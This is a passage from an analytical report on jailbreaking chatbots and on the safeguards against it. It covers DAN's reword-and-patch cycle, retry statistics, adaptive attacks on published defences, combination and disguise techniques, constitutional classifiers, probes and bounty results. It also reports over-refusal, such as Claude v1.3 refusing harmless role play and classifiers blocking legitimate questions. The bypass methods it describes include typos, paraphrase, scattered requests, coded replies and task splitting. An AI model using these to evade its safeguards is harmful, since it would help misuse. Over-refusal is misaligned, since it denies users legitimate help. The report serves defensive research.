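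*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns that differences of this kind can mislead even when researchers have standardised everything else. Mazeika and colleagues, who created HarmBench, a widely used set of jailbreak tests, found that measured success rates fell as the models' answers got longer, and recommended fixing the length for every model. The paper suggests that the judge may be at fault instead, in which case a fixed length would hide the error without removing it. Researchers would have to check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand, separately for each model and attack method, before they could say how much of a difference in success rates is real.

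## Why patched safeguards are bypassed again

A measured success rate also goes out of date, because developers keep changing their models in response to new jailbreaks. Typically, a working prompt spreads through forums until the developer notices it. The developer then adds the prompt, or similar examples, to the training data for refusals or for a moderation classifier. The prompt stops working, and users reword it until it works again. The DAN prompt went through this cycle several times before OpenAI released GPT-4.

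### The race over DAN

A Reddit user posted DAN 5.0, the version with the points game, on 4 February 2023. Three days later, users had posted DAN 6.0 and SAM ("Simple DAN"), and Motherboard noticed signs that OpenAI had already added more filters. In Motherboard's test, ChatGPT still agreed to play DAN but refused, in character, to say the worst word DAN knew.

OpenAI could respond quickly because it was updating ChatGPT's model every week, as its technology chief, Mira Murati, told The Washington Post in December 2022. Leyla Hujer, whose company Preamble worked with OpenAI, told Tech Monitor that inventing training attacks by hand was tedious, so Preamble had one language model attack another. Users had an easier job because they only had to reword an idea that had already worked.

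### How long the prompts lasted

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, mostly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. They grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 families. About 90% of the families had fewer than nine prompts, and these circulated for 42 days and involved two accounts on average. The larger families averaged 208 days and 24 accounts.

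Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread further and attract more variants. That is plausible, but the durations measure how long people kept posting the prompts, which may be longer than the prompts worked. Three of the 11 largest families also still had new prompts when the collection ended in December 2023, so some families probably lasted longer than the recorded durations. The original DAN family ran from January to October 2023, and Shen and colleagues think OpenAI's patches may have ended it.

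To find out how well the prompts worked, they took five from each of the 11 largest families. They combined each prompt with 390 forbidden questions on 13 subjects and asked everything five times, which came to

11 × 5 × 390 × 5 = 107,250 attempts.

A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question. With the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the jailbreaks raised the average success rate from 24% to 51% for hate speech and from 9% to 62% for fraud. The best prompts reached at least 99% on both.

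Shen and colleagues then repeated the test on three successive versions of GPT-3.5.

| Share of GPT-3.5's replies that answered the question | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked plainly | 41% | 41% | 42% |
| Average prompt from the 11 largest families | 69% | 67% | 10% |
| Best prompt from the 11 largest families | 99.8% | 99.7% | 48% |
| Best of 129 prompts from smaller families | 100% | 100% | 87% |

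The rate for plain questions is high because the subjects include political campaigning and financial advice, which GPT-3.5 usually answered questions about without a jailbreak. The June version hardly differed from the March one. The November version stopped most of the prompts, and about 71% of the prompts from the large families worked less than 10% of the time. But three of the less popular prompts still worked more than 80% of the time.

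### What the November update blocked

After the November update, people using an average jailbreak succeeded much less often than people who asked directly. When Shen and colleagues put harmless questions into the blocked prompts, the model refused even to add one and one. They infer that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard against the jailbreak prompts themselves, which is probably why the jailbreaks did worse. The model was evidently no less willing to answer the questions, since the success rate for those asked without a jailbreak didn't fall.

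A safeguard that recognises particular prompts may miss them when the wording changes. Shen and colleagues found that random typos in 5% of the words raised the prompts' average success rate from 10% to 39%, and the best prompt's rate from 48% to 78%. With typos in 10% of the words, the best prompt reached 86%. Having a language model rephrase the prompts, or translating them into Chinese and back, raised the average to between 34% and 38%. Fewer than ten rewordings usually produced a prompt that did better than the blocked original.

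The average had been 69% in March, so the patch kept about half its effect. But undoing the other half didn't require a new idea. No collection of old prompts covers every text that can exploit the model's competing objectives. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face told Motherboard that safety measures added after a model has learned from toxic text are "inherently limited". Jernite said developers could choose the training data more carefully, but that this takes much more work and money.

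### The cost of blocking more

A developer could train a model to refuse role play in general instead of just DAN's wording. Anthropic seems to have done so with Claude v1.3, which then refused harmless role play as well. Shen and colleagues compared the meanings of the prompts they had collected and found that most jailbreaks were close to ordinary requests for games and stories in which ChatGPT plays a character. A filter broad enough to catch every future DAN would probably block many of these requests too.

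Over-refusal also gives people a reason to look for jailbreaks. DAN 5.0's creator called jailbreaking a response to "needless, over-the-top censorship", as Pero reports in *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*. Riedl, the Georgia Tech professor, told Metz that he had used a jailbreak to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a college basketball tournament, which it would not otherwise do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that people jailbroke ChatGPT because the company had not yet worked out how to give them enough control over it. Giving users more control might reduce the number of hobbyists searching for prompts that criminals can copy, but it would not discourage the criminals.

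### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose an attacker has ten variants of a prompt, each of which independently works 20% of the time. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

If a patch halves each variant's rate to 10%, ten variants give 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%, and twenty give 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%. The attacker can therefore make up for the patch by trying about twice as many variants. The same is true of any low success rate *p*, because two tries at half the rate both fail with probability

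(1 − p/2)² = 1 − p + p²/4.

This is only slightly more than 1 − p, the chance that a single try at the full rate fails.

Real variants aren't independent, since a patch that stops one rewording of DAN may stop all ten. Requests also differ in difficulty. If the variants work 40% of the time on half of the requests and never on the other half, the average success rate is still 20%, but ten tries succeed on just under 50% of the requests instead of 89%. Further tries add almost nothing.

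Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) account for this variation in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* by assuming that each request has its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). After a large number of tries *N*, the share of requests that have never succeeded is roughly proportional to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests are very resistant. With α = 0.4, a value they use in a simulation, 76% of the requests that have not yet succeeded will still not have succeeded after twice as many tries.

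One method used the results of 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries. Its predictions were accurate to within two percentage points on average, while a simpler method was off by about 12. An attack that succeeds more often than another on a single try may succeed less often after many. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack started behind another but had overtaken it by the fifteenth try. A developer that tests each attack only once may therefore patch the less dangerous one first.

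Some attackers may not need variants at all, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested Llama 2 7B, an old open model, on 50 forbidden requests. The model answered none of them on a single try. When researchers sent each request 100 times, unchanged, another language model acting as judge counted at least one reply as an answer for half of the requests. The true share may be much lower. If the judge wrongly counted just 0.7% of replies as answers, independently each time, it would make at least one such error in 100 replies about half the time.

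Account bans change the sum because they limit the number of tries. Suppose that one failed try in five gets the account banned. A variant type that works 10% of the time then succeeds before the first ban with probability

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 36%,

however many variants the attacker has prepared. At a 20% success rate, the figure would be 56%. Halving the success rate now does lasting damage to the attacker's chances, unless the attacker can open another account.

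If a banned attacker can open a new account, a ban mainly delays them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) explains how a developer could measure this delay. During the main test, the developer tells its red team when it would have banned them, but lets them continue. It then adds a penalty to their recorded time, based on how long a separate team needs to get round the identity checks. Suppose each try takes five minutes, a new account takes two hours, and one failure in five leads to a ban. An attacker with a 10% success rate needs ten tries on average, or 50 minutes, and the nine failures bring an average of 1.8 bans, which add 3.6 hours. Someone who copies a working prompt from a forum avoids nearly all of this delay, because the prompt's author has already made the failed attempts.

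### Attackers see the defence before they act

A developer has to choose a defence in advance, and attackers can then study it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, retested 12 published defences. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. With attacks adapted to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of them.

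The original tests had mostly reused known attack prompts or run general-purpose attack programs without adjusting them. Nasr and colleagues instead had programs generate prompts, score the results and use the scores to improve the next batch. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

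Nasr and colleagues tested ten of the 12 defences against prompt injection, so most of their evidence isn't about jailbreaking. But the two defences they tested against jailbreaks did no better. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds optimised instructions to the prompt, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model on examples of attacks.

The Circuit Breakers result matters most for patching, because a patch also trains a model on known attacks. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a prompt injection defence that used the same approach, rose from 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues point out that training on a fixed set of attacks had earlier failed to protect image classifiers too. Generating new attacks against the classifier throughout its training helped, but only against attacks of the kind used.

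These rates show that attackers can break the defences, but they don't measure how much effort it takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed plenty of computing power, and in their tests of separate detectors they gave the attack program the detector's confidence score, which chatbot users don't normally see. But the contest participants often had much less information and still bypassed the defences.

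### Old tricks in new combinations

A developer that has blocked ten tricks separately still has 45 possible pairs and 120 sets of three to worry about. Combinations were the strongest attacks on GPT-4 in tests by Wei and colleagues, and newer refusal training may not have solved the problem.

In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) attacked gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI had trained to reason about its rules. They combined three familiar techniques: presenting the harmful answer as a bad example in a lesson, giving the model an expert role, and asking it to rate its own answer. The first technique alone succeeded 14.3% of the time, and all three together 71.4% of the time.

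The study, published in April 2026, used 70 prompts, ten for each of seven subjects that included phishing and fraud. But its detailed results count subjects, not prompts, and the two rates are exactly one and five out of seven, so the sample is smaller than those percentages suggest. By Fisher's exact test, a difference that large between two groups of seven would occur by chance about 10% of the time. Adding the expert role as a third technique to the lesson and the self-rating did not improve the results.

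Shida and colleagues believe that the combined tasks overload the model, leaving it less capacity to apply its rules. Their experiment can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that the refusal training contained few such combinations.

GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (December 2025) reports that developers have programmed their systems to stop DAN attacks, the most famous example of role play, but that role play can still succeed, particularly in combination with other techniques. The document is a short overview with no tests of its own, but Cisco's later tests, in which role play was the most successful strategy, are consistent with it.

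New abilities also create gaps that earlier patches couldn't have covered, as happened when GPT-4 learned to read Base64. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (August 2026) described how encrypted instructions got past the filters of Grok and Gemini. The filters couldn't read the encrypted text, but both chatbots could run code to decrypt it.

### What patches achieve

Patching still helps, because most people who share jailbreaks aren't persistent experts. In Shen and colleagues' data, 79% of the accounts that posted a jailbreak did so only once. Someone whose copied prompt no longer works has to look for another, learn to alter it or give up. GAO's covert investigators had to improvise after the published prompts they started with failed. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, even though they broke every detector they tested.

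A patch can also block jailbreaks other than the ones that led to it. *Rapid Response* (2024) took a few examples of each new jailbreak, generated many similar ones, and used them to retrain a guard model, a classifier that screens a chatbot's conversations. The success rate fell substantially, both for the kinds of jailbreak included in the training and for kinds that were not, while refusals of harmless requests rose only modestly. This is better than blocking a list of known prompts, but the test jailbreaks were not designed to defeat the retrained guard. The results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that an attacker who adapts to the guard would succeed more often.

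How quickly developers patch jailbreaks also matters. Clymer and colleagues describe an imaginary developer that updates its models every 24 hours, using jailbreaks found by its own classifiers, on the internet and through a bounty programme. It also buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a beginner might pay. Many copied prompts would then work for only a day or so. The developer aims to make bypasses take long enough to deter most people from attempting serious harm, rather than to stop every bypass. These delays deter phishing less, because phishing emails are quick to write by hand.

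GAO says that safeguards need continuous development and significant resources, while developers' incentives mainly favour performance over security.

### Whether to publish a jailbreak

A developer can only patch a jailbreak it knows about, but developers haven't always responded to private reports. Kumar told Tech Monitor that OpenAI didn't answer his early warnings until his prompts had spread on Reddit and Twitter. Shen and colleagues notified four developers and a prompt-sharing website. By the time they submitted their paper, only LMSYS, the group behind the open model Vicuna, had acknowledged the findings.

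Adversa AI had a similar experience in 2026. It reported its attack on Grok to xAI on 3 June and received an acknowledgement but no timetable for a fix. It could still reproduce the attack on 19 August, the day before it published. Adversa AI didn't report the attack on Gemini to Google, because Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. The attack's success rate on Gemini had still fallen sharply by August, before publication, and Adversa AI doesn't know whether Google changed its filters or the model.

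The best evidence that publicity helps defenders is that people who wanted their jailbreaks to last tried to keep them private. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking one another not to post prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. These users evidently expected developers to patch a public prompt sooner than a private one. One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

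Until the patch arrives, though, publication gives criminals the head start that Heather Frase of GPT-4's red team warned about. Publishing is riskier still with open models, because a developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. Nasr and colleagues argue that keeping their attacks secret would be more dangerous, since developers would go on trusting defences that don't work. This is a good reason to publish the method and the success rates, but it doesn't remove the risk or require publishing a finished prompt that works on a current chatbot.

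Adversa AI published the principle of its attack but withheld the working prompt. The company profits from the attention, since the same post advertises a product for blocking such attacks, but this compromise is sensible. Developers learn that their filters can't read encrypted instructions, and casual users get nothing to paste into a chatbot. Skilled attackers could probably reconstruct the prompt, but they depend least on other people's prompts.

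## Classifiers that raise the cost of a bypass

Developers usually patch a jailbreak after someone has found it. Anthropic tried to get ahead of attackers by training separate moderation classifiers on forbidden exchanges that language models had written in bulk and disguised in many ways. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version of this system. It is meant to block only information that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, not phishing emails or hateful text. But few filters have been tested so thoroughly in public, so the results suggest how much a classifier can achieve under favourable conditions.

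Sharma and colleagues designed the system mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work reliably across a whole subject. A beginner who wanted to build a weapon would need detailed answers to a long series of questions and couldn't tell wrong answers from right ones, so a trick that works on one question in ten would be of little use. Stopping universal jailbreaks is also easier than stopping every harmful sentence.

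### Written rules and synthetic examples

The "constitution" in the name is a list of rules, written in ordinary language, that describe forbidden and permitted content. The chemical weapons version allows a chatbot to explain high-school chemistry or list common medicines, but not to help anyone acquire or purify restricted chemicals. The permitted categories limit refusals of harmless requests, because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples might learn to flag chemistry in general.

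Sharma and colleagues turn the rules into classifiers in four steps:

1. A language model without refusal training writes requests that cover every category, then writes harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Language models translate and paraphrase the examples, change the system prompts, and apply known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
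3. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new attacks, including long and multi-turn ones.
4. Anthropic adds harmless text collected from contractors and fine-tunes two language models on the whole set. One learns to judge prompts and the other to judge replies.

The second step addresses mismatched generalization. Ordinary refusal training contains few forbidden requests in Yoruba or in cipher, but a program can generate as many as the developer wants. If a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule and generate new examples. The attacks in the training set still come from descriptions of old jailbreaks and whatever a model can invent, so a person may think of one that the set lacks.

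### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

Chatbots display their replies a few words at a time. A classifier that waited for the full reply would either delay it or hide it after the user had read it, as ChatGPT did in 2023. Anthropic's output classifier estimates after every token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

Training such a classifier is awkward because each example has one label for the whole reply, and a harmful reply may begin with several innocent sentences. Sharma and colleagues found that it helped to use the highest score so far:

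score after *t* tokens = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_t)

This matches how the system works in practice, since it can't reverse a decision to stop. But each training example then corrects the classifier only at that example's highest-scoring token, which can make learning unstable. They suggested starting with the separate scores and gradually moving to the maximum.

The input classifier screens prompts, partly to protect the output classifier. It learns to block prompts that try to set up a code, because a coded reply may look harmless to a classifier that can't see the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues' impossibility proof relied on this kind of code.

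### The bounty and the automated test

Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced red teamers, to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. A language model graded each answer by comparing it with a checklist based on what an unguarded model would say.

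Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so they describe the total as more than 3,000 hours. No participant got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. At a similar level of detail to the unguarded model's, the best attempt got answers to six. The participants extracted some harmful information, but none found a universal jailbreak.

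One apparently successful bypass in the reports resulted from a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. The classifier had worked correctly, but an attacker would still have benefited.

The prototype also refused too many harmless requests for Anthropic to release it. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical system from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and tested it automatically on jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data. With the classifiers, the chatbot refused more than 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% without them. On real traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the chatbot took 23.7% more computation.

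The 3,000 hours and the modest drawbacks therefore belong to different systems. The evidence for the practical system is also weaker, because the test attacks were fixed in advance and couldn't adapt to the classifiers. Nasr and colleagues later showed how misleading such tests can be.

### Reading the prompt and the reply together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material, such as a long piece of code, and have the model put them together. An attacker could also get the model to disguise its reply, for instance by giving dangerous chemicals the names of food flavourings. A classifier that reads only the reply cannot determine what those names stand for.

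Such disguises make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on graduate-level science questions asked normally, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues consider the difference between the two attacks worrying because it suggests someone could find a disguise that harms the answers even less.

They replaced the separate classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which judges a reply together with the prompt that produced it. It first reads the prompt alone, then rereads the conversation as each new batch of tokens arrives. Having the prompt may help it interpret an odd set of names. Scattered pieces also become easier to recognise once the model starts assembling them. The new classifier needed about 50% more computation than the old pair because a larger model read the replies.

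In a new round of red teaming, Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and counted a jailbreak as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Red teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system (1.9 per 100,000) and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier (0.9 per 100,000).

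This halving of the rate could be due to chance. If the two systems were equally hard to break, and the 15 vulnerabilities fell at random among the 921,000 queries, two or fewer would fall in the exchange classifier's share about 25% of the time. Successful attacks also took longer on the exchange classifier, but there were very few of them. Four jailbreaks answered all eight questions on the old system, after an average of 27 hours of work by the attackers' own account. One did so on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

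### A cheap first stage

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computation. Cunningham and colleagues run a smaller classifier on every exchange and send only the suspicious ones to the larger classifier, which determines whether to block them. The smaller classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm only triggers a second check.

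The average cost per exchange is

c₁ + e × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and e is the share of exchanges that the first passes on. Here the small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10%, so the pair cost roughly 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 times as much as running the large one on everything. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the computation to less than a fifth of what the single exchange classifier needed.

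Red teamers in the bounty found no universal jailbreak for this two-stage version. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty's result depends on who took part and how much time they spent, so it can't establish that no universal jailbreak exists, even with a top reward of $35,000, as in this case.

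The final version replaced the small classifier with a *linear probe*, which reads the guarded model's internal activity instead of its text. At each token, the probe multiplies the numbers that make up this activity, *a*, by learned weights, *w*, and converts the total into a probability:

P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b),

where b is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model has to compute its internal activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

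Probes react to single words, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. Because some harmful replies start innocently, they also gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. The probe therefore wasn't penalised for treating a harmless opening as harmless, but it was penalised heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

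On a collection of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two made different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than either alone. One likely reason is that the probe uses the guarded model's internal activity. If the model can decode a hidden request, that activity may reflect the request's meaning even when a smaller classifier cannot decode it. This would partly achieve the parity between safeguard and model that Wei and colleagues asked for in 2023, without running a second model of the same size.

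| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Computation (old pair = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. All three newer systems judge the exchange as a whole, so their results can reasonably be combined. Together they had eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the old pair, a result at least this good would occur by chance about 4% of the time. However, Anthropic changed the questions, the rewards and the guarded models along the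 way, which may also have affected the results. The saving in computation is much better established than the gain in robustness.

### False alarms in ten million exchanges

A refusal rate well below 1% sounds negligible, but popular chatbots handle enormous numbers of conversations. In ten million exchanges, the two published rates come to

10,000,000 × 0.38% = 38,000 refusals for the 2025 system, and

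10,000,000 × 0.05% = 5,000 for the final version of 2026.

Most of the drop from 38,000 to 5,000 came before Cunningham and colleagues changed the design, so it can't be credited to the exchange classifier and the probe. When the researchers rebuilt the old design for comparison, it refused 0.073% of traffic, or 7,300 exchanges in ten million.

Probably very few of these refusals are correct. Suppose that one exchange in 100,000, or 100 in ten million, is a real attempt to get weapons information, and that the classifier catches 95 of them. Then 95 of the 5,000 refusals are justified, and the other 98% stop someone with a legitimate question. Chemistry teachers and biologists would presumably receive far more than their share. The 5,000 refusals are tolerable only because the system guards against a catastrophe and because the vast majority of users never encounter a refusal.

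### Why weapons chemistry is easier to guard than email

The low rate also depends on the subject. Few people ask a chatbot about anything close to nerve agents, so even a crude classifier that blocked the whole topic would inconvenience few users. Requests for emails are common. If 5% of exchanges included a request for an email or letter, and a fraud classifier wrongly blocked one in 50 of those, it would refuse 0.1% of all traffic, twice the total for Anthropic's final version.

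The overlap between harmful and harmless requests matters even more. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests by the government body, notes that a category with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend without blocking useful ones. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to scale up production of a restricted chemical, whereas most requests for a password-reset notice are innocent. A thief's notice may use the same wording as a legitimate one.

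An attacker also needs much less from the chatbot for fraud or hate. In its tests, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as serious only if it drew detailed answers to most of the questions, but one passable phishing email or one hateful paragraph can be enough for these attackers. A classifier that made universal jailbreaks rare could still let through enough single successes for either purpose.

A developer could write a constitution for fraud, and it would probably catch crude scams, but catching careful scams would also mean blocking many legitimate notices.

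### Expert hours per universal jailbreak

The UK institute measures a safeguard by how long its own specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. In tests of safeguards against biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart, that time rose about 40-fold, from ten minutes to more than seven hours. The specialists used an already public weakness against the first system but had to develop a new attack for the second.

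They succeeded both times, and the UK AI Security Institute says it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The improvement is that a bypass now takes more effort. Seven hours is little time for a determined expert. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, though that delay protects a system only while the attack stays private.

Progress has also been uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, compares the times taken to bypass safeguards: five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The comparison doesn't single out phishing or hateful text, but both belong to the second category, which developers have defended less heavily. Open models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

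More capable models weren't reliably safer. Across the models in a public attack competition, scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences. This is compatible with the findings of Howe and colleagues, who varied size while holding the training method constant, whereas companies train and guard their models differently.

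Expert hours may become a less useful measure as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's red team sending thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot until one got through. The team also got hacking tips from the then-newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours.

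The difficulty of a bypass can also be measured in money. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that it found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken, and costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models. An attacker who can choose among chatbots can pay to jailbreak only the cheapest one to break, provided it is capable enough for the job.

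### Guarding against hacking

Anthropic has since extended the design to cyberattacks, a much wider subject with many legitimate uses. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the UK institute built a jailbreak within a few hours that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, the jailbreak also worked for multi-step actions, though it didn't complete a long attack. SC Media quotes the institute's warning that these times came from a compressed test in a new setting and aren't comparable with its other results.

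A separate jailbreak led to US export controls. The model returned at the start of July 2026 with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That is a good result for a patch, but it applies to a technique Anthropic already knew about.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, describes a probe that screens all traffic and a classifier that examines whatever the probe flags. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a user whose harmless request is blocked often gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

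To limit false alarms, Anthropic had to draw fine distinctions between tasks. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where the search is more often part of an attack. Anthropic admits that the classifiers still block some harmless work because it chose a wide safety margin. However, they block less defensive programming than Fable 5's classifiers did.

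Outside testers had little success. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting Fable 5.1 to produce a complete working attack by itself. In ten sessions, its testers split a task into individually permitted requests, and in four of those sessions they eventually obtained a working attack with help from a weaker model. Glukhov and colleagues had described this "mosaic" method. Anthropic plays down the results because it expects that weaker models could probably have done as well alone, but it has not measured this. An automated attacker from Gray Swan got useful information on two of 100 questions with both harmful and legitimate uses, and on none of 100 clearly harmful ones.

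Anthropic also tested the model without these extra safeguards on plainly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model responded harmlessly to 94.7% of them with no system prompt and to 99.5% with the system prompt used on Claude's website, which cut failures by about 90%. In longer conversations, reviewers found the model slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. OpenAI published a similar bypass of GPT-4 in 2023.

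Fable 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI has put more of its recent effort into the model's own refusals. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks. Although the tests were different, this suggests that much of GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance to those attacks came from the classifiers around it.

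### Judging the account as well as the message

Account-level enforcement uses a person's history to decide how to treat their next request. OpenAI applies more conservative safeguards to accounts it considers higher risk. According to its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, it has also trained that model to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI has also improved its safeguards' use of context from several conversations, which is the natural way to counter mosaic attacks.

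Bayes' rule shows why the history is so useful. Take the classifier from the earlier example, which flags 95% of real attempts and about 0.05% of everything else. A flag then multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by

0.95 / 0.0005 = 1,900.

If one in 100,000 of an account's exchanges is a real attempt, a flagged exchange has about a 2% chance of being one. If another account's history suggests a rate of one in 100, the chance is 95%. The developer can therefore use the same classifier for both accounts but be stricter with the second.

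For phishing, this is more promising than a better text classifier, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued. But attackers can open new accounts or spread their work over several, and someone who needs only one email leaves no pattern. People who study hate speech or fraud for a living may also look like offenders. Anthropic handles the equivalent problem in its two guarded fields by vetting organisations and giving approved ones access to Mythos, the same model as Fable with looser safeguards.

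### Removing the material from training

Classifiers and account checks work only while the developer runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can switch off its classifiers and cheaply remove its refusals. A developer can instead try to keep a model from learning a dangerous ability by leaving the relevant texts out of its training data. The UK institute reports early evidence that this can work without damaging harmless abilities, but says it is still unclear how precise or effective it is in practice.

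Hacking ability would be hard to remove from a model without weakening other skills, because much of it is ordinary programming and patient reasoning, which most developers would want to keep. Phishing relies even less on specialised knowledge. Even if a developer deleted every known scam from the training data, the model would still learn from genuine letters how a bank addresses its customers.

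## How much a bypass adds to phishing and hate campaigns

An offender who can't get past a chatbot's refusals can still write the text by hand, ask for it without mentioning its purpose, or download an open model and run it with no outside filter. A jailbreak helps the offender only to the extent that it works better than the best of these alternatives. Several experiments have measured the alternatives for phishing, but there is much less evidence about hateful text.

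### Finding out about the target

OpenAI's red teamers found GPT-4 useful for drafting phishing emails, but not a ready-made upgrade for social engineering. OpenAI also reports that the model was no better than existing tools at gathering information about a target. Someone who jailbroke GPT-4 in March 2023 could use it to write competent phishing emails, but still had to choose targets and learn about them.

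In *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) used a short program to collect the Wikipedia page of every British Member of Parliament elected in 2019. GPT-3.5 condensed the pages into biographies, and OpenAI's models then wrote personalised emails to more than 600 MPs. An email cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity and needed only a few hours. Hazell never sent the emails, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would have believed them.

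Hazell used a very simple jailbreak to get around GPT-4's refusals, splitting the request into steps that looked harmless. Hazell also tried an open model with 30 billion parameters. Its better emails were about as good as GPT-3.5's, but others were irrelevant to the recipient.

### Three experiments that counted clicks

Some studies, such as *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), only ask people how suspicious an email seems, because testing it on the person it targets raises ethical concerns. Three others sent the emails, with links to a harmless page, and counted the people who clicked.

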